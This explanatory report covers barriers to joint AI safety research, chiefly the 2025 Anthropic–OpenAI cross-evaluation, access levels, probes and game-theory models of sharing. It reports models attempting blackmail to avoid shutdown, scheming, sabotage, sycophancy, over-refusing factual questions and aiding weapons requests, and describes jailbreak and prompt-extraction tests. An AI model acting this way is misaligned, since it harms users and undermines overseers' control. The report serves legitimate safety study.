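# Why AI labs, rival states and regulated firms struggle to do safety research together

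## What would each party have to hand over to do safety research together?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through malfunction or misuse. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do much of this research in-house. Universities, independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also work on it from outside these companies. Some of the work would go better if several organisations did it together. For example, one lab may have a good test for a fault in another lab's model, and a hospital may have seen a failure that no lab has come across. But these organisations are often competitors, answer to rival governments, or work under strict privacy law, and each holds something it will not readily share with the others.

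The most valuable of these secrets is usually the model itself. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of simple computing units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. When the model processes a text, each layer also produces numbers called activations, which change with every input and form a record of the computation.

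### Working in parallel and working jointly

Some forms of cooperation require parties to give up very little secrecy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into "coordination" and "collaboration", though it acknowledges that scholars do not agree on these terms. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge a shared view, or when they agree on common goals and then pursue them independently, in parallel. Collaboration means pursuing a shared goal jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without setting up any joint effort to act on it. Its example of collaboration is the US and UK government institutes for AI safety testing a model together.

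By the same definitions, the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026) is mostly coordination. It is a list of research priorities that Singapore's AI safety institute published after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, who could agree on it without giving anyone access to a model. Joint safety research is evaluation, interpretability or alignment work that two or more organisations carry out together, so it counts as collaboration, and the partners have to provide the material itself.

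### Evaluation, interpretability and alignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects. Examples in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, include tests of dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, tests of whether a model tends to deceive or sabotage, attempts to break its safeguards, and "uplift" studies of how much it helps a person carry out a harmful task.

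All of these require a model and questions to ask it. The owner supplies the model, often in an unusual version, such as one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what the model can do. The evaluator supplies the questions, the scoring rules and the elicitation techniques, which are ways of prompting that draw out a model's best performance. Evaluators guard their questions because once a model has been trained on them, its score no longer measures ability or safety, a problem called benchmark contamination.

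*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, the privacy-software group OpenMined and several partners, describes the dual confidentiality problem, in which a model's owner must hide the model from the evaluator, who must hide the test from the owner. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through the owner's ordinary interface shows the owner every question in plain text. If the owner instead sends the evaluator a copy of the weights, it hands over the product of a huge investment and, possibly, a dangerous tool.

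Interpretability research tries to establish how a model arrives at its outputs by examining what happens inside it. One of its simpler tools is the probe, a small classifier that works on activations. To build one, researchers run texts that they have already labelled, say as honest or deceptive, through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. For a linear probe the formula is

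p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length that says how much each one counts, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Probes, which read a model's activations, can settle questions that a transcript cannot. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two specially trained models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. One was telling the truth and the other was lying, but nothing in the visible text showed which. A probe separated the two cases with a score of 99.5%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The researchers could check the probe's results because the models were built for the purpose, but nobody knows the right answers for a commercial model.

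Access to a model's internals can also help show that something is absent, which is hard to show from outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can try many conversations and report that none showed pandering. It would be much stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the model would then lack the information it needs to pander.

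The owner of a good probe usually can't just lend it out, because the numbers in w refer to the activations of one particular model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a test on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer, so a probe from one can run on the other unchanged. On trivia tasks, probes scored 96.6 on the model they came from and 48.0, about chance, on the other. Re-expressing both models' activations relative to a shared set of reference examples raised the cross-model score to 94.0, but somebody still has to run those examples through the new model and read off the activations. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) adds that moving to another vendor's model, or to one of a different size or architecture, typically requires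 freshly labelled data as well. So a lab that wants to use its probe on a competitor's model needs either the competitor's activations or the competitor's agreement to do the fitting, in which case the competitor needs the labelled texts.

Alignment research aims to make models do what their developers intend. Singapore AISI notes that "alignment" has several incompatible definitions, some of which mention an AI's goals and values. It adds that much current work settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" because scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's systems have. In practice, this research changes how a model learns, so it requires materials that other kinds of research can often do without: training data, the examples that teach a model to refuse, the training code, and earlier versions of the model. Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider can judge a claimed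 fix far better with the data behind it and the model's weights from before and after. A partner who wants to improve the fix must also be able to retrain the model.

Incident records, which describe cases where a system failed or someone misused it, are useful for all three kinds of research. Evaluators can use them to build realistic tests, interpretability researchers can try to explain the failures, and alignment researchers can try to correct them. Public collections are limited because, as Bucknall and colleagues observe, the existing databases rely on news articles. The companies and customers involved hold the remaining records.

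### Levels of access

Researchers use terms from software testing to describe how much of a model an outsider can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scheme that Hurel and colleagues later adopted.

With black-box access, the outsider sends inputs and sees outputs. This can include seeing the model's written reasoning before the developer edits it, testing versions saved at different points in training, and switching off safety filters. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as some activations and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and may let the outsider fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access lets the outsider see and change all of the model's internal states and retrain it towards any objective they choose.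 Hurel and colleagues include the architecture, training data and development documents at this level, whereas Casper and colleagues put data and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because a partner could receive the weights without them, or the reverse.

Interpretability needs the deepest level of access because it studies what happens inside the model. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of methods, fixed test sets and hand-made attacks work with black-box access, but mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a behaviour, is impossible with either black-box or ordinary grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues, however, count a view of some activations as grey-box access, which could be enough for a simple probe at one layer. The probes in *Telling FIBS* covered six layers spread over most of the model's depth, and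 an experiment that changes an activation to see the effect needs still more access.

Outsiders could study a model's weights without receiving a copy of them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the outsider can run any analysis on the model through an interface on the developer's own servers but cannot copy the parameters. They consider it an unsolved problem to design an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once. For now, according to Trask and colleagues, access to frontier weights tends to go only to evaluators with deep relationships with the owner, such as its employees.

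A partner also needs information and time. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure from minimal to comprehensive. For training data, minimal disclosure is a list of the topics and sources that the developer left out, while comprehensive disclosure includes the make-up of the dataset, the methods for filtering it, and a supervised way to search it. They also cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. Even if nothing leaks, longer access takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

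More access improves research but also increases the exposure of the party granting it, and the two effects are hard to separate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that, resource limits aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

### Four parties and their secrets

Suppose four organisations want to work together. Lab A has an unreleased model. Lab B, a competitor, has a private set of deception tests and a probe that reads model internals. Hospital group C uses AI models in its clinics and has records of the models' failures, which include patients' details. State institute D has classified tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

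| Party | What it would gain from the others | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Checks for deception and weapons knowledge that it cannot run itself; real clinical failures to correct | The outputs of an unreleased model; activations or weights; perhaps training data |
| Lab B | A trial of its tests and probe on a strong model that it did not train; realistic cases from C | Test questions, labelled texts, the design of the probe |
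| Hospital group C | An explanation of the failures, and a model less likely to repeat them | Patients' data; its own mistakes in care |
| State institute D | Early knowledge of what a new model could do in the wrong hands | Classified biology; which dangers the state takes most seriously |

A and B could begin with black-box tests. B's questions would pass through A's servers, where A could log them and, deliberately or by accident, train on them. If the answers looked suspicious, B would want to use its probe, which would need refitting to A's model. Either A would have to give B the model's activations, or B would have to give A its labelled texts and its method. It is hard to avoid both, because fitting the probe requires the texts and the activations in the same place.

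A's engineers would want C to hand over the exact text that the model received, because a note that it "suggested the wrong dose" would not let them reproduce the error. That text may contain a patient's age, diagnosis and history, and removing those details could remove whatever caused the failure. B has reason to want the same records, since Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection of 163,016 transcripts, which they believe to be the largest and most diverse of its kind, is largely artificial.

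D's questions are themselves sensitive, because a good question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous reveals something to whoever reads it. D would also prefer to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, but that is the version A has most reason to keep on its own premises. Publishing the scores in full would be unsafe too. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a precise measure of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to build a model with that capability.

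### The usual ways of sharing a secret

Long before AI, firms and governments had ways of sharing confidential material that relied on promises, reputation and courts. In each of them, an outsider sees the secret, and the owner then depends on how that person behaves.

- A confidentiality contract forbids the recipient to disclose the material or use it for other purposes, and relies on the owner being able to discover a breach and prove it in court.
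- Two companies can appoint a clean team, a small group cut off from their product staff, which studies both sides' material and reports only agreed findings; they rely on its members to keep what they have learned out of their later work.
- A trusted third party, such as an independent evaluator that runs B's tests on A's model, is only as good as its independence, its skill and its own security.
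- Where a government acts as convenor, the parties rely on its legal authority and its rules on secrecy, and on its not using what it learns against them.
- Reputation in repeated dealings needs no document at all, but it relies on each side valuing years of future cooperation above what it could gain by cheating once.

Most real cases combine several of these. Casper and colleagues offer financial auditors as a model for AI. These auditors work under non-disclosure clauses and written terms of engagement, and in the United States they must also follow statutory independence rules. In AI, the government route has been used steadily. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its American counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers.

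## What have competing labs managed to do together so far?

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This is still the fullest example of competing AI labs doing safety research together. Labs have also written a paper together, exchanged warnings through an industry body and issued a joint statement about a discovery, but none of these required one lab to let another examine its models.

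### How the 2025 exercise worked

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models could run with reasoning on or off.

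All six models were already on the market. OpenAI reached Claude through a public API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its reply. Both companies relaxed some "model-external" safeguards, such as filters around a model, because these would have interrupted the tests. The models kept any tendency to refuse requests that they had learned in training, which the tests were partly meant to measure.

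### OpenAI's tests of Claude

Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether Claude prioritizes conflicting instructions correctly. A company that builds an app on a model gives the model standing instructions in a hidden "system prompt", which should override what a user types. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and simulated users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3, when a user pressed them over several turns to break a rule in the system prompt. However, those conversations came from human testers attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged to Claude, which may have different weak points.

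OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It took 60 questions on topics that its policies prohibit and disguised each one in about 20 ways, such as by translating it into another language. An automated grader scored every answer for "badness", and the main measure was the average of 1 − badness over the worst 10% of attempts. Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the transcripts and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap, because the grader often marked a tactful redirection as a failure. Claude did have one clear weakness, which was that it would sometimes answer a harmful question if the user asked how people had done such things in the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted this better.

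In a milder test, the model had to act as a maths tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin, which OpenAI called "arguably surprising". The most effective attack, a calm message from a supposed fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the model's teaching, worked on six of the seven model set-ups.

The labs' models differed most on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI asked the models for details about real people and for short answers to difficult trivia questions, without letting them browse the web. The Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, refused up to 70% of the time. On the trivia test, their refusals varied by topic. Both refused about a third of the history questions, but Opus 4 refused 62% of the music questions and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. OpenAI's models nearly always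 attempted the trivia questions, so they gave more correct answers and many more wrong ones.

The two Claude models made fewer errors than o3 on the trivia questions because they declined to answer more often, but their ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same. Sonnet 4 was right on only a quarter of the music questions it answered. The test was artificial because the models could not browse the web, and OpenAI adds that such questions are almost trivial for models that can.

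The last group of tests concerned scheming, OpenAI's term for behaviour such as lying, deliberately underperforming, or gaming a task. Working with Apollo Research, OpenAI had built 13 scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave and then to lie about it. One gave the model an impossible programming job, to see whether it would falsely report success. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. If a model schemed in kᵢ of the runs of scenario i, its overall score was

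S = (1/13) × Σ (kᵢ / 100).

By this measure, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on schemed more. The two companies' models scored almost the same overall, although OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models. A model that always schemes in one scenario and never in the other 12 averages about 0.077, and so does a model that schemes about 8% of the time in every scenario. To distinguish such cases, OpenAI also counted how many scenarios had rates of exactly zero, below 0.05 and below 0.5.

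### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on AI systems to do the testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) describes agents built on Claude that held thousands of long simulated conversations with the models in unusual situations. A separate investigator agent ran 50 open-ended audits of each model, of about 100 turns each. Anthropic's researchers also wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model had a chance to do something harmful, such as leak documents or deny someone medical care.

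Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any of the models, and o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. They gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic as finding GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect".

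All the models tested, from both companies, also showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In the worst cases they endorsed a simulated user's delusions, which happened most often with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. All of them would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down when a scenario gave them a strong incentive and a clear opportunity. Claude models succeeded more often in tests of subtle sabotage, which Anthropic attributed mainly to their greater general skill at such tasks. After allowing for that skill, Anthropic found o4-mini relatively effective at sabotage.

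The two labs got opposite results on whose models refuse too much. Anthropic counted inappropriate refusals in extreme edge cases and found the most in o3, at about 4%, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI counted refusals to answer factual questions and found that Claude refused far more often than o3. A customer who read only one report could get the wrong idea of which models are more cautious.

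### What the labs learned from each other

OpenAI reported learning a modest amount from the exercise. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified "generally align with our own active research priorities", and that it had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models. The newer findings came from situations that OpenAI did not prioritise in its own testing, including whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and conversations about spirituality and gratitude. The exercise also gave OpenAI a reason to re-examine some of its tests.

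OpenAI's clearest finding about Claude was its refusal rate on factual questions, and OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay specific attention to it. OpenAI also found that Claude sometimes behaved worse with reasoning switched on, both in one jailbreak test and in the scheming scenarios. Anthropic may already have known about these problems without publishing them, but a competitor has less reason to leave an awkward result out of its report.

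Some comparisons were unfair because the labs were unfamiliar with each other's products. Anthropic ran most of its tests through text-based software that does not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of its tests also depend on writing the opening words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's API does not allow outsiders to do. Claude models also did much of the summarising and scoring, and may have favoured answers that resembled their own.

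OpenAI ran into a similar mismatch. Its API has a layer of instructions, the developer message, that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left it out to keep the comparison fair. When it put the developer message back into the maths-tutor test, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. OpenAI concluded that exact comparisons were not possible and that nobody should make sweeping claims based on the results.

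The exercise also involved little secret material. Each lab got black-box access to models the other was already selling, with some filters relaxed. Neither shared weights, so interpretability researchers could not have done their work this way. The tests were less protected than the models, since each lab could normally read the questions sent to its API. The results came too late to affect the release of the models tested, and by the time they were published, OpenAI had replaced its flagship with GPT-5.

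After the exercise, Anthropic spread its methods in a way that needs no partner's consent. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Any lab can use Petri privately on its own models, which makes testing easier but doesn't give the lab a rival's view of the results.

### The dispute over access to Claude

A few weeks after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. This happened on 29 July 2025, according to WIRED, which broke the story on 1 August and is quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, and the two companies published their safety results on 27 August, after the dispute.

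Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its service to "build a competing product". Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation. *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to its Claude models* (Ha, 2025) reports, citing WIRED's sources, that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare Claude with its own models at coding, writing and safety.

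Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI defended its access as serving industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. The companies disagree partly about the purpose of that access. If OpenAI learns that Claude handles a dangerous request better than GPT-5 does, it can use that to make GPT-5 safer, which also makes GPT-5 a better product. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

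Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the cut-off had nothing to do with the joint exercise. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, it affected a different team at OpenAI. Zaremba's account fits the order of events and the fact that the two companies went on to publish together. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude and hoped such joint work would happen more regularly.

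The episode also showed how much outside testers depend on the model owner's permission. A team that works through an API can lose access overnight, and an owner that promises to exempt safety testing still decides which tests qualify.

### Attempts to repeat the exercise

The two companies tried to arrange another round, and in September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news service, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year, under which each would test the other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. Each would get API access to models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

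The draft would have given the arrangement a firmer legal basis but would not have deepened the access. The promise not to keep data would have reduced the risk of benchmark contamination, but the tester would have struggled to check that the other side honored it. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article on an investment news site, that the deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage.

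On 15 September, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), that OpenAI was working with its two main competitors on steps to address safety issues, as the industry debated whether to slow development. By early December 2026, competing labs had published no joint exercise on unreleased models or model internals, apart from trials in secure enclaves, which use special hardware to hide the model from the tester and the test from the model's owner.

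### A paper, an exchange of warnings and a joint statement

Labs have found it easier to cooperate where nobody needs access to a competitor's model. In July 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a position paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The paper argues that developers can catch some bad intentions by reading this text, because models often need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. It also warns that changes in training could produce models whose written reasoning no longer reveals what they are doing. It recommends that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor and consider the results when training and releasing them.

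The 2025 tests gave an early example of why labs might want to compare findings on this. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit in its written reasoning when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided the language of lying even when it went on to deceive. A monitor that looks for open admissions would probably catch more of o3's lies than Opus 4's, and a lab that studied only its own models could miss the difference. But the paper did not commit any company to sharing its models' reasoning with another. Each lab could follow the recommendations on its own, so the result is closer to coordination than to collaboration, as Bucknall and colleagues use those terms.

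The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives companies a standing channel for sharing confidential information. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced AI. The agreement covers warnings about problems but does not oblige members to let others test their models.

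The best-documented use of the channel protects the companies' commercial interests as well as safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, in violation of the companies' terms of service. Bloomberg called the collaboration rare. The three companies compete, but all of them lose if an outsider copies their models, and a report of suspicious activity reveals much less than a copy of the model would.

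In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had made the discoveries separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, before telling the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government alluded to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the labs and the government as coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

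The companies did not name the affected algorithms in the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer family of encryption methods based on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Both are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

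The companies announced this work jointly but did it in parallel. The announcement mentions consultation with the government, but it does not mention the companies exchanging methods or either one testing the other's unreleased model. Keeping the methods secret had an obvious safety purpose, because publishing them could have helped attackers before defenders replaced the weak algorithms. The secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs found the same flaws, or whether they would have found them sooner by working together.

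### How much secret material changed hands

The table below ranks the completed cases by how much secret material passed between competitors, from least to most. The position of the cryptography statement is uncertain because the companies may have shown each other more than they have disclosed. The abandoned 2026 contract would have ranked alongside the 2025 exercise, since it offered the same kind of access to released models.

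| Case | What competitors are known to have shown each other | What they are not known to have shared |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on written reasoning, 2025 | Arguments and recommendations, which they also published | Access to models or private training methods |
| Cryptography statement, 2026 | The existence of separate findings, and an agreed public text | Methods of attack; the unreleased models |
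| Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, 2026 | Signs that outsiders were trying to copy their models | Weights, training data or test sets |
| Anthropic and OpenAI exercise, 2025 | Outputs of released models with some safeguards relaxed; questions from in-house tests | Weights, activations, training data or unreleased models |

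## Why do labs hold back safety work that would benefit them all?

A lab that finds a way to make its models safer has a reason to tell its competitors, because an accident with any lab's model could bring public anger and new rules on all of them. It also has a reason to keep quiet, because the method took time and money to develop, and a competitor that gets it for free can spend its own on getting ahead. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that calls this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it does better by not cooperating.

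### A game of sharing and withholding

A small game shows how this can happen. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Two labs each have a safety method the other lacks, and each must decide whether to share it without knowing what the other will do. A shared method is worth 3 to each lab, including the one that shares it, because it lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both. The lab that shares also loses 5, the value of the lead it gives up.

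| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| Lab A withholds | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both share, each lab gains 3 from its own method and 3 from the other's, loses 5 by sharing, and ends up with 1. But Lab A does better by withholding, whatever Lab B does. It gets 3 instead of 1 if B shares, and 0 instead of −2 if B withholds. Lab B faces the same choice, so both withhold and get nothing. Game theorists call withholding the dominant strategy and this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

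Adding more labs raises the total value of sharing but does not change a lab's decision to withhold. Among six labs, one shared method would be worth 18 in total. Its owner would still give up 5 by sharing it and receive only 3 of the 18, so it withholds the method.

Labs meet more than once, however, and that can change the answer. Suppose they play a new round each time they develop new methods, and each lab stops sharing for good once it catches the other withholding. Let δ be the weight that a lab gives to the next round compared with the present one. A lab that keeps sharing expects 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A lab that cheats gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing holds if

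1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

This weight, δ, depends on how patient the lab is and how likely it thinks another round is. A lab might value next year's gains at 95% of this year's but see only a 70% chance that the competition will continue on similar terms. Its δ is then 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is just too low to sustain cooperation. So a lab that expects someone to win the race soon has less reason to keep its side of a bargain. In its charter, quoted by Felstead, OpenAI expresses concern about the last stage of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

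Cheating is also more tempting if it takes a long time to discover. If it goes unseen for four rounds, the cheater collects 3 in each of them, and sharing holds only if

3 × (1 − δ⁴)/(1 − δ) ≤ 1/(1 − δ), which means δ⁴ ≥ 2/3, or δ ≥ 0.90 approximately.

A lab doing joint safety research may well be slow to notice that its partner is holding back. The partner could hand over an old version of a method, or leave out the step that makes it work. The lab could not easily tell from experience, because the benefit of a good safety method is often that an accident doesn't happen.

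The answer changes again if the shared accident would cost twice as much, because each method is then worth 6 to each lab. If the other lab withholds its method, a lab gets 6 − 5 = 1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. If the other lab shares, a lab gets 7 by sharing and 6 by withholding. Each lab therefore does better by sharing, even without a promise from the other.

More generally, if a method is worth b to each lab and sharing it costs c, a lab gains by sharing alone when b is greater than c, and the pair gains when 2b is greater than c. The dilemma arises when c lies between b and 2b. In repeated play with quick detection, sharing then requires δ ≥ c/b − 1, where δ is the weight a lab puts on future payoffs. If b is 3, reducing the cost from 5 to 4 would lower the required weight from two thirds to one third, so protecting a sharer's lead can help as much as making the labs more patient.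 A lab that thinks a serious accident is unlikely has a low b, and therefore the least reason to share.

### How a race affects safety

A lab that values its lead highly has more to lose by sharing safety work, and may also take fewer precautions with its own models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

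A team gets 1 if its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more to winning than taking risks does.

The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and the cut makes that win more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

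s = µ/(en),

with s capped at 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding teams increases the risk, because a team with a small chance of winning has little to lose by making its win more dangerous.

Knowing more about capabilities usually increases the risk of disaster too. The table shows this risk, calculated from the model's formulas with µ = 2 and the highest enmity, e = 1.

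| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team can see the others' capabilities, even the strongest team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. For five teams that can all see each other's capabilities, halving enmity reduces the risk from 67% to 45%.

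Both patterns have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. If skill matters little and enmity is low, a race in which all teams know each other's capability can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

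The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that joint safety research could make the race either more or less dangerous. A lab that tests a competitor's unreleased AI model learns how strong the competitor is, and such knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and they note that secrecy can hinder trust. Their model can't show which effect is larger because it treats enmity as fixed. It also doesn't include safety methods that one team could share with another, and it assumes that the first success ends the race, whereas labs have so far released one AI model after another.

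Some people who left OpenAI have described similar pressure. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Jan Leike, who resigned as the company's head of alignment in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another safety researcher, who resigned a few months later, wrote that even if one lab wants to act responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up". These are two people from one company, but the second describes the race model almost exactly.

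### Why labs can't simply sell their methods

A lab might be willing to give up some of its lead if its competitors paid for its safety methods. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why such a sale is difficult. A buyer wants to know what information is worth before paying for it, but "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he no longer needs to pay.

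Suppose Lab A offers to sell Lab B a training method that stops a model from lying about failed tasks. If the method is a short recipe, B can use it without paying as soon as A explains it. If A refuses to explain it, B has to guess what it is worth. Arrow suggested that a buyer in this position might go by the average value of similar information in the past. A lab with an unusually good method would then get too low an offer, giving it another reason to keep the method to itself.

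The problem would disappear if A could keep full legal control over the use of its method, because B would have to pay to use it even after hearing the explanation. Arrow thought the law could provide only part of this protection, because it is hard to define a piece of information precisely and distinguish it from similar ones. He gave the example of a metal found to resist heat. Another inventor who hears of this and tests chemically related metals is using the discovery without using the metal. Similarly, a lab that hears that a competitor fixed a fault by changing its training data knows where to start looking for its own fix.

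Arrow noted that information also spreads when people use it or move to another firm. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This may help labs near each other but is unlikely to reach labs in China, according to the post.

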